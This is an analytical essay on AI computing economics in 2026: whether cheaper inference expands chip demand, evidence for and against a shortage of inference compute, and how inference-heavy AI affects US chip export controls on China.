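### Why demand might stop growing

Fortune (2026) writes that investors are putting about 2% of GDP a year into AI computing on the premise that demand is nearly infinite. Some companies have already limited their spending. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Fortune, capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee.

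A cap of this kind stops spending from growing, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the need for chips. A company that always spends its full budget buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, so its elasticity of demand is exactly one. If the price halved because tokens need half as much computing, the company still needs the same number of chips. The same would happen if spending on tokens settled at a fixed share of costs. Bain expects that share to reach 30% of operating expenses, with staff making up the other 70%, so on its forecast the limit is well above what most companies spend today. Greater efficiency reduces the number of chips companies need only when they stop using up their budgets.

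Some current AI use may also be worth little. Rogelberg describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees use as much AI as they can because companies such as Meta and Amazon reward it. An employee trying to reach a token target doesn't care what the tokens cost, so this use inflates the growth figures but isn't evidence that cheaper AI creates valuable new work. It could disappear quickly if managers drop the targets. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of its size.

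Even useful demand can run out for particular tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 OpenRouter's customers chose much less capable models for translation than for programming, and showed little interest in paying for better ones. A company with a fixed number of documents to translate needs fewer chips as translation gets cheaper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* makes the same point about evaluation, where use may hardly grow if a company has few further checks worth making. Agents can use computing without a person reading every result, so the usual reply is that human attention doesn't limit demand, but a company still has to want what the agents produce.

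Sceptics often compare the AI boom with the telecom boom of 1996 to 2001. Companies borrowed about half a trillion dollars to lay optical fibre, while a technique for sending many colours of light down one strand multiplied each fibre's capacity by ten to a hundred. Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash that followed, but revenue didn't keep up with capacity, and shareholders lost more than $2 trillion, according to divergentcompute. Traffic had grown less than capacity, so much of the fibre went unused.

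The newsletter's proposed test of the AI boom is whether revenue grows more than tenfold when the price of AI falls tenfold. This is a much harder test than Jevons's. Use must grow more than a hundredfold, which requires an elasticity above 2, whereas total computing rises at any elasticity above 1. The demand for chips could therefore grow while the companies that bought them fail to earn back their money. This matters for strategy because a crash would hurt lenders and shareholders but leave chips that a government or a new owner could use.

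### When the number of chips is fixed

The Jevons condition assumes that buyers can get more chips. A country under export controls, or a group running a stolen model on a few servers, may not be able to. If its total computing is fixed and the computing needed per task falls by a factor of *e*, it can do *e* times as much work with the same chips. A strong Jevons effect in the world market doesn't cancel this gain, but it does change how the gain compares with everyone else's.

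Suppose a rival with a fixed number of chips completes 10 tasks while the rest of the world completes 90. Efficiency then improves tenfold for everyone, and the rest of the world can add or retire chips to match its demand.

| Elasticity in the rest of the world | Rival's tasks | Rest of the world's tasks | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 285 | 26% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 2,846 | 3.4% |

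With an elasticity of 1.5, the rival falls far behind in relative terms while doing ten times as much work as before. A government trying to stay ahead in research might be satisfied with that. One that fears a certain number of cyberattacks would not be, since the rival can now run ten times as many of the same kind. (In the first row, the rival may not have 100 tasks worth doing either, in which case it has chips to spare.)

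The rival gets these gains only if it learns of the improvements and can apply them to its own chips. OpenAI reports that better kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. If the whole saving comes from using less chip time, the same chips can serve a quarter more requests. Kernels are often specific to one type of chip, so a rival with different hardware would have to write its own.

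The whole world's supply of chips is also limited in the short run, because new chip factories take years to build. A gain in efficiency therefore changes the price of using a chip before it changes the number of chips. After an *e*-fold gain, suppliers have to lower the price of each task by a factor of *e*^(1/*η*) to sell *e* times as many tasks, so what a chip earns changes by a factor of *e*^(1 − 1/*η*). After a tenfold gain, a chip would earn a tenth as much as before with an elasticity *η* of 0.5, and about 2.2 times as much with an elasticity of 1.5. In practice, better models also shift demand and chip production keeps growing, so rental prices alone aren't enough to estimate the elasticity. Together with delivery times and unmet orders, they can show whether computing is scarce.

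## Is computing for inference now the scarce input?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the newest AI chips could produce if all of them ran one large model, Kimi K2.6. The estimate covers the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumed that each user would get at least 35 tokens a second. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million.

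Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. It concluded that a shortage was probably near, especially for agents, because they work with long inputs.

The supply figures are too low in that they leave out 60% of the world's computing power, but too high in that they include all of the newest chips, even those busy training models or running experiments. They also treat all input as new text. Agents mostly reread cached text, so 500 million is probably much too low for them, provided the chips have enough memory to hold the cache.

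### Where the demand figures come from

Epoch AI extrapolated the range for demand from software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. There are about 30 million of them worldwide, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which implies about 14 million daily users. Epoch AI then assumed that all of these daily users used as much AI as staff at Meta or Apple.

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Assuming 25 input tokens for each output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At Apple, some engineers may spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At Meta's rate, 14 million users would use roughly 200 million output tokens a second, and at Apple's rate they would use roughly 4 billion.

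The upper figure is far above what customers now buy. Apple's $300 is a limit, and if 14 million engineers each spent that much every weekday, they would pay over $1 trillion a year. By comparison, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $105 billion.

Actual traffic gives a lower figure. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimated about 5 billion a second for all providers together. These counts almost certainly include input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, Google was generating about 130 million output tokens a second, and all providers together were generating about 570 million.

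Even if every request had 128,000 tokens of input, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could process about 64 billion tokens a second, counting input and output together, so the world's whole traffic would use about 8% of their capacity. That would leave a large surplus if every model were the size of Kimi K2.6, but Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5, a leading model at the time, is significantly larger. Many of Google's tokens, though, are in search summaries, which probably come from smaller models. Nobody can convert the token counts into chip time without knowing the mix of models.

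The tenfold growth rate comes from the same counts, so it has the same weakness. It may also overstate the growth in computing if the counts include cached tokens. Suppose total tokens rise from 100 to 1,000 while the cached share rises from half to 90%. Chips then have to process only twice as many tokens from scratch, 100 instead of 50.

If demand did grow tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the time until demand overtook supply would be:

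years = log(supply / demand) / log(10 / 3.4)

| Input per request | Supply, output tokens a second | Years, if demand starts at 200 million | Years, if demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 0.8 | already short |

Epoch AI's figures are therefore consistent with a shortage that has already begun or one four years away. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of companies that serve models. This makes short inputs less representative and the lower rows more relevant, though the correction for caching still applies.

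### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI's published growth rates for computing range from 2.5-fold to 4.6-fold a year. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 2.5-fold a year since 2024 for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. These two rates differ mostly because they cover different periods. Both are based on quarterly sales, but Emberson's includes 2023, when those sales grew about sixfold.

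The total stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while after such a surge. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, by the end of 2025. That was three times the total a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million in 2025. If sales rise 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the total a year earlier. This is close to the 2.6-fold rise in raw computing that Epoch AI reported in November.

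Capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold over the same period because new chips improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that accounts for all three. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports some of the results. A GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, though it is only 2.5 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. Part of the gain comes from connecting 72 chips in a rack, since chips of the same generation in groups of eight each do about half as much agent work.

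The 4.6-fold figure is the best one to compare with demand from agents. If that demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 4.6-fold, the ratio of demand to supply doubles about every 11 months, compared with every 8 months if supply grows 3.4-fold.

Neither rate is sure to last. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of shipments of the chips Broadcom makes for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

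### Rents and rationing

A shortage of computing should raise chip rental prices or lead sellers to limit how much each customer can use. Both happened in the first half of 2026. The hourly rental price of an AI chip rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded them for off-peak use.

The rise in rents is stronger evidence than it looks, because chips normally lose value as better ones arrive. Performance per dollar of new AI chips has grown by 49% a year, so the owner of an old chip would ordinarily have to cut its rent by about a third each year to stay competitive.

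Anthropic also agreed to rent from its competitor xAI an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its computing in 2025. Its total spending on computing has kept growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Rents later in the year are harder to interpret because the available measures differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, customers of specialist cloud companies paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The advertised price was 29% higher, a gap about as large as the whole rise in early 2026, so switching between measures could suggest a false rise or hide a real one.

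In the last week of November, the rent for a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and the rent for the newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 rents also rose, though one week's changes are weak evidence of a trend. On Li's index, a B300 in a group of eight does about 13 times as much agent work as an H100. If people rented chips only for agents, an H100 should cost about 80 cents an hour when a B300 costs $10.85. H100s rent for much more than that, so customers either use them for other work or can't get enough of the newer chips.

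Industry statements suggest a shortage. In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, the company reported that cloud providers were running at full capacity and that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at twice the original price. The summary is weak evidence because software wrote it and because Nvidia benefits when its chips seem scarce.

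Developers' own staff now compete with customers for chips. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Epoch AI found that total use by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month. These figures show how much AI people will use when they don't pay for it themselves. They don't establish a shortage, because a company would have to turn away paying customers to allow this much internal use only if it had no spare chips, and with idle chips it could allow it almost for free.

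A chip shortage can also slow answers without raising prices. MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, tested Nvidia's new Vera Rubin rack in November. With five requests at once, the rack produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 per user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but only 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. A provider can therefore serve many more people at busy times by slowing everyone down, so stable prices don't prove that it has enough chips.

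### Signs of slack

OpenAI's price cuts in July are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage, because a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to cut one model's price by 80%. But that cut applied to the cheap Luna and not to the powerful Sol. In May, Epoch AI had predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. The predicted shift to smaller models fits what happened, but Sol's price did not rise.

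OpenAI's revenue also appears to have stopped growing. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts it at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Flat revenue could mean the company had no chips for new customers, but then it would have had reason to raise prices. It could also mean customers used more tokens at lower prices, or some left for competitors.

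Much of the world's computing is also outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the working total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half. The rest includes chips that run open models, produce images and video, and select the posts and advertisements people see on social media. But a laboratory that pays enough can rent some of it, as Anthropic arranged to do in April 2026 with CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company.

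That reserve could run out within a few years. If two laboratories together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the total.

The strongest argument against a lasting shortage is the number of chips on the way. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) forecasts how many agents could run at once on the chips produced from 2025 to 2027. According to Stewart, those chips could run 30 to 170 million agents with frontier models, or nearly 2 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model. Running day and night, the frontier agents alone would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United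 States.

Li and Bye then calculated that if just 20% of those chips' computing served paying customers at current prices, revenue would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. Either prices will fall a long way or some of the computing will go unsold. A large fall in prices would not be unusual for AI, so the calculation is not enough to predict idle chips, but it does make a worsening shortage seem less likely.

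In May, Epoch AI's researchers extrapolated the number of tokens people use and warned of a shortage. In October, they extrapolated how much people pay and warned of a possible glut. Revenue is the better guide to lasting demand, because free search summaries and tokens used to meet a manager's target inflate the token counts. On the evidence up to December 2026, companies that wanted to run the largest models on the newest chips faced a shortage, at least in the first half of the year. The case for a general shortage of inference computing is much weaker.

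### Chips or something else

A long queue for AI doesn't prove that chips are the binding constraint. If they are, more chips would increase output, and the other inputs must be partly idle. Shortages of different inputs should therefore raise different prices and leave different inputs unused.

| Binding constraint | What should get dearer | What should stand idle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rent for chips, including old ones | Electricity and finished buildings |
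| Memory | Memory chips | Arithmetic units waiting for data |
| Electricity and buildings | Space in data centres that have power | Delivered chips |
| Finance | Borrowing | Factories that make chips |
| Checking and adoption | The time of people who can review AI's work | Installed chips |

Memory is the scarcest input for making AI chips. Li and Bye based their forecast on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can finish.

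Memory also limits what installed chips can do. Nexithon Technologies reports a test in which WEKA, which sells data storage, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran an eight-chip B300 server for eight hours at a time with 512 coding sessions in progress. When the server could keep cached text only in the chips' own memory, 60% of its work on input was reprocessing text it had already seen. Adding a shared store of ordinary flash memory raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. Both companies stand to gain from this result, and a server with fewer sessions or a better cache would gain less from the added storage. Still, a shortage of chips can partly be a shortage of cheap storage, which is much easier to fix.

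Installation delays have kept some chips out of use. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Some of the rest were in transit or with server makers, so not all of the gap reflects a shortage of buildings or power. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it took only weeks. A large data centre still takes about two years to build, so electricity and buildings could become the main limit if chip production grew faster than builders expected. CNAS found that chips were the tighter limit in 2026.

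Finance may be the next limit. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, while a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these rates imply that the total performance of chips sold should grow 2.5-fold a year, which matches the actual growth. If spending stopped rising, that growth would drop to about 1.5-fold a year, even with no shortage of factories or power.

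Spending can't rise by 70% a year for long. It was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from investors, who will want evidence that customers are paying for the chips.

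Whether customers pay for agents' work depends on whether they can use it. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, on its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Somebody has to correct work that falls short of that standard, and buying more chips doesn't provide more people to do so. If a shortage of those people were the main constraint today, chips would stand idle and rents would fall sharply. Rents did not fall sharply in autumn 2026, but that doesn't show how much of the work on those chips customers will keep paying for.

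## Does heavier inference make chip export controls more effective?

Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits, which mainly restricted computing speed. The chip trains models slowly, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory and 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100, which the rules then kept out of China. Somala notes that the H20 generates tokens about 20% faster than the H100, roughly in line with its 18% bandwidth advantage, because bandwidth limits the speed of token generation. Rules meant to deny China the best chips therefore allowed sales of one that was better than the H100 at an increasingly important task.

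### The case for a ban

In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, urged the US government to block sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion, enough to more than double the number in China. IFP argued that the export rules dated from a time when inference played little part in developing leading models, whereas developers now used it to write training data, run reinforcement learning and get better answers from finished models. It also said that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so each H20 for China used factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer.

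Somala's main additional reason was that a government that waited until inference was clearly decisive would act too late. Export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, because buyers stockpile chips before a ban and keep using them. Nvidia sold the H800, an earlier chip for China, until October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using their stockpiles long afterwards. Somala expected the delay to be longer for inference, because old chips stay useful for it.

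Chinese factories could not have made enough chips to replace the H20s that the three companies had ordered. Huawei planned to make 100,000 of its 910C chips and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025, and a 910C runs models at about 60% of the speed of an H100. Even if the 910B were as fast as the 910C, the planned output would have equalled about 200,000 H20s, or 15% of the order. IFP estimated that Huawei had enough parts for about a million 910Cs in total. Many of those parts came from TSMC through shell companies, a route that a new American rule was supposed to close.

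IFP also thought the order was probably already illegal, because a separate rule bans exports for use in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. To stay below that size, the buyers would have had to split the chips among nearly 500 data centres, each with fewer than about 2,700 H20s, which IFP considered unlikely because large sites are more efficient.

That reasoning is sound for training, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but weaker for inference. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes and fit in a server with eight H20s, so a site with 2,700 chips could run hundreds of copies without links to other sites. Buyers who want H20s for inference therefore have less need for a supercomputer. IFP had stronger evidence against Tencent, which appeared to have trained a large model on H20s.

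### What Washington decided

Soon after IFP's article appeared, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule. Exports stopped for three months. In July 2025, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

Later that year the administration agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, in return for a 25% tariff. Under the detailed rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, the Commerce Department decides on licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule covers chips that score below 21,000 on an official measure of arithmetic performance and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

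IFP had proposed a bandwidth limit to keep inference chips out of China. The government adopted a bandwidth limit but set it far above the H20's 4,000 gigabytes a second, in a rule that allowed chips better than the H20 into China. The rule's other conditions are closer to what IFP wanted. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, and shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half the amount American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

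On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

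Beijing seems to have been a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than Washington. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Beijing was refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

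On 17 November Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping these chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth under licence in the previous quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. If the chips sold for $25,000 to $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 96,000 of them, equivalent to less than half a percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

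By then the government had moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of rented chips. In May its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States. But they could still rent the same chips from a foreign data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides Chinese companies with computing above a set threshold. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

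Congress may write some of this into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months. Blackwell is the generation after the H200, which Washington could still license case by case.

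### Users, agents and practice

Inference computing can add to a country's strength in three ways. The most familiar is serving many users, which spreads AI through the economy and earns money for more chips.

Computing power also limits how many agents a country can run at once. Somala emphasizes agents that do AI research, since more of them can explore more ideas in parallel. But these agents need chips for experiments as well as for reasoning, and experiments made up most of the cost in METR's speedrun test. A country with many chips like the H20 but few that are fast at arithmetic might be able to run many research agents but not enough of their experiments.

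Inference also helps to build the next model, for example through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This is the hardest of the three uses to see from outside.

1. The developer collects problems that a program can mark, such as coding tasks with tests.
2. The current model attempts each problem many times. This is ordinary inference, the same work as answering customers.
3. The program scores the attempts.
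4. The developer's software adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what the good attempts contained and less likely to write what the bad ones did.
5. The developer copies the new weights to the chips that produce attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 problems, and in each round the model attempts every problem 64 times, writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. One round produces 12.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that a rack running Kimi K2.6 with short inputs produces 400,000 tokens a second. At that speed, one round would take a rack about nine hours, and training takes many rounds.

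Some of that work is wasted. In methods that compare attempts with one another, the model learns nothing from a problem if all 64 attempts succeed or all fail. As the model improves and starts solving problems on every attempt, the developer has to find harder ones, which usually need longer attempts.

Writing the attempts can take more chip time than learning from them. Learning from a token needs about three times as much arithmetic as writing it, because the software also has to work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed. But Somala reports that chips use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity while writing, compared with 30% to 50% in training. Writing a token therefore occupies a chip for 1 to 1.7 times as long as learning from it. If the developer discards most attempts and trains on the best, writing takes up a much larger share of the chip time.

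A chip that trains slowly can therefore still help with training. A developer can have H20s write the attempts and save its few faster chips for adjusting the weights. The attempts don't depend on one another, so chips at different sites can share the work. That suits China, where many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips are really scattered groups, according to An Lin, an Alibaba Cloud researcher whom Somala quotes.

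A developer can also train a new base model on the best attempts, much as DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on the results of its own search. Reinforcement learning then turns the new base model into a better reasoning model, which writes better solutions. Somala expects such loops to compound and that a small early lead in inference could therefore become decisive.

A loop doesn't guarantee that, however. If each equal improvement takes ten times as much computing as the one before, progress slows unless the better model also greatly reduces the computing needed for the next round. A rival may also be able to train on text written by someone else's model, which saves it part of the cost of producing its own.

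### What a lead in chips is worth

Performance often rises with the logarithm of computing, so ten times as many chips don't produce answers that are ten times as good. For a given model:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(total computing / number of tasks)

A country with *R* times as much computing as its rival can complete *R* times as many tasks at the same quality, or complete the same number and score *b* × log₁₀ *R* points higher on each. The table below sets *b* at 25, as in the earlier invented example, so each tenfold increase in computing adds 25 points. The last column assumes that every year, better algorithms triple the work the same chips can do, which is the central estimate in *The Price of Progress*.

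| Lead in computing | Tasks at equal quality | Score with an equal number of tasks | Time until the rival can do what the leader does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times as many | 7.5 points higher | 8 months |
| 5 times | 5 times as many | 17.5 points higher | 18 months |
| 10 times | 10 times as many | 25 points higher | 25 months |

The last column provides the simplest argument for the view that export controls slow China without stopping it, because it applies even if China gets no new chips.

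An efficiency gain that reaches both sides changes nothing in the table, and the difference in quality between them stays the same. Heim and RAND argue that the side with more chips gains more, which is true in absolute numbers. If everyone becomes three times as efficient, a leader goes from 100 tasks to 300 while a rival with a fifth of the chips goes from 20 to 60, so the difference grows from 80 tasks to 240.

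Whether running more tasks brings more power depends on the tasks. Five times as many customer-service agents probably do about five times as much useful work, but research agents probably make fewer than five times as many discoveries, since some will find the same things, as METR's agents did in the speedrun. In cyber conflict, a modest advantage in quality could matter more than the number of agents if it lets one side find a flaw before the other can repair it.

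Critics of the controls reply that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, as Brookings suggested in January 2025. The usual example is DeepSeek, which found a way to shrink the stored context a model needs by more than 90%, letting older chips handle many more users. Somala takes this argument seriously and calculates a scenario in which China has one-fifteenth of the United States' hardware but is 30 times as efficient, and so runs twice as much inference.

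The figure of 30 comes from the difference in price between R1 and o1. That difference includes OpenAI's profit margin as well as any difference in computing, so the figure probably overstates DeepSeek's advantage. R1's weights are also public, so American companies could run the same model on their own larger stock of chips. Chip scarcity can shift the balance only if the efficiency gains it prompts stay in China, for example if Chinese laboratories keep them secret, which Somala considers possible. Otherwise, scarcity may speed up progress everywhere and leave the ratio between the two countries unchanged.

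### Old chips have lost more value than expected

Somala's case assumed that a chip one generation old can do 60% to 70% as much inference as a current one, because arithmetic speed had been growing about threefold every two years but memory bandwidth only about 1.6-fold. New chips therefore offered less of an improvement when memory was the limit. On that estimate, a chip two generations newer would do two to three times as much inference as the older one.

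The gap is much larger for agents, because Nvidia also improved memory and the connections between chips. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 does about 25 times as much agent work as an H100.

If an H20 does 1.2 times as much agent work as an H100, which is generous given the H20's weak arithmetic, the whole order of 1.3 million disputed H20s would do as much of this work as about 62,000 GB300s. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s by the end of 2025. The H20s would still have been valuable to companies with few other chips, but they could not have brought China close to the American total.

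Agents seem to strengthen the case for controls on the newest chips and weaken the claim that stockpiles of older chips will keep a country competitive for years. The H20 argument was right that arithmetic speed is a poor measure of an inference chip, but better inference chips appeared sooner than it implied.

### What Chinese companies do and say

IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek has done unusually well with limited hardware, so its view of the bans is useful evidence. But the statement doesn't distinguish between training and inference, and a chief executive may have reasons to blame a foreign government for the company's difficulties.

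Company spending is better evidence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent committed $16 billion to a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules, so they expected to need a lot of inference and could not find enough domestic chips for it.

They also went abroad. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), Chris McGuire describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that he calls a Chinese shell company. Megaspeed had no customers and little money at the end of 2023. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers shipped without a licence because the company was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

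Nobody has published a reliable total for the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, but a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies gives a rough idea of the scale. Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. That is 10% to 14% of annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate, and roughly five or six times what licensed sales to China would have earned at the same pace. Some of the loss may come from customers in the five newly restricted countries who have no connection to China, but the forecast still suggests that rented chips mattered far more to Chinese companies than the H200s that Washington debated for a year.

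Beijing could refuse H200s even while Chinese companies were short of computing power, because the government and the companies have different interests. The government can accept a shortage for a few years to build up a domestic industry, while ByteDance has to serve its users today. Feldgoise's explanation is an analyst's inference about Beijing's motives, but it fits the fact that the government let some chips through for the largest companies.

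Domestic chips now lead the Chinese market, according to James. This is weaker evidence of plentiful supply than it sounds, because a supplier can lead a market while meeting only a fraction of demand if its main competitor is absent. Showing that the controls no longer matter would require evidence that Chinese chips are available in the numbers and at the quality buyers want.

Chinese models have stayed fairly close to the frontier. R1 appeared four months after o1. DeepSeek's V4 Flash is well behind GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2, but it is a cheap model, so it isn't a fair measure of the best Chinese labs can do. Critics treat results like R1's as proof that the controls have failed.

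Such results would be stronger evidence if Chinese companies had trained their models on the chips they were allowed to have. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Grace Blackwell chips, but it doesn't say who examined the models. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If that is right, the models' quality is better evidence of gaps in the controls than of how little computing a good model needs.

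Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people or agents can use a model. A laboratory could match the best models on every benchmark and still be unable to run even a tenth as many copies as its leading competitors. Comparing usage would be more informative, but lower usage could also reflect weaker demand.

Rhodium Group's criticism that the policy rests on untested assumptions still applies. The evidence shows that Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could legally buy and paid heavily to get them, but not how much more they would have achieved with unlimited access. The controls were never tight enough, or absent for long enough, to allow a comparison.

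### Inference is easier to spread out

With heavier inference, a rival loses more for each chip it is denied, but chips can also become harder to withhold. Pre-training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working closely together, which are hard to hide or to rent unnoticed. The same number of chips can run agents or generate practice attempts for training while spread across many small sites in different countries.

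The November rule is meant to address this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a licence is required once a data centre provides Chinese companies with a combined arithmetic performance of 12 million on the official measure. About 570 chips that each score 21,000, the ceiling in the January rule, would reach that threshold. Sites that share resources and balance work between them count as one, and an operator that starts serving Chinese customers later also needs a licence.

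A customer who rented just under 570 such chips at each of 60 unconnected sites would have about 34,000 in total. These chips would be nearly useless for pre-training a large model but quite adequate for running agents. Whether regulators would treat the sites as linked might depend on how the customer divided the work among them. Morrison Foerster expects the method of adding up sites to be a major subject of public comments.

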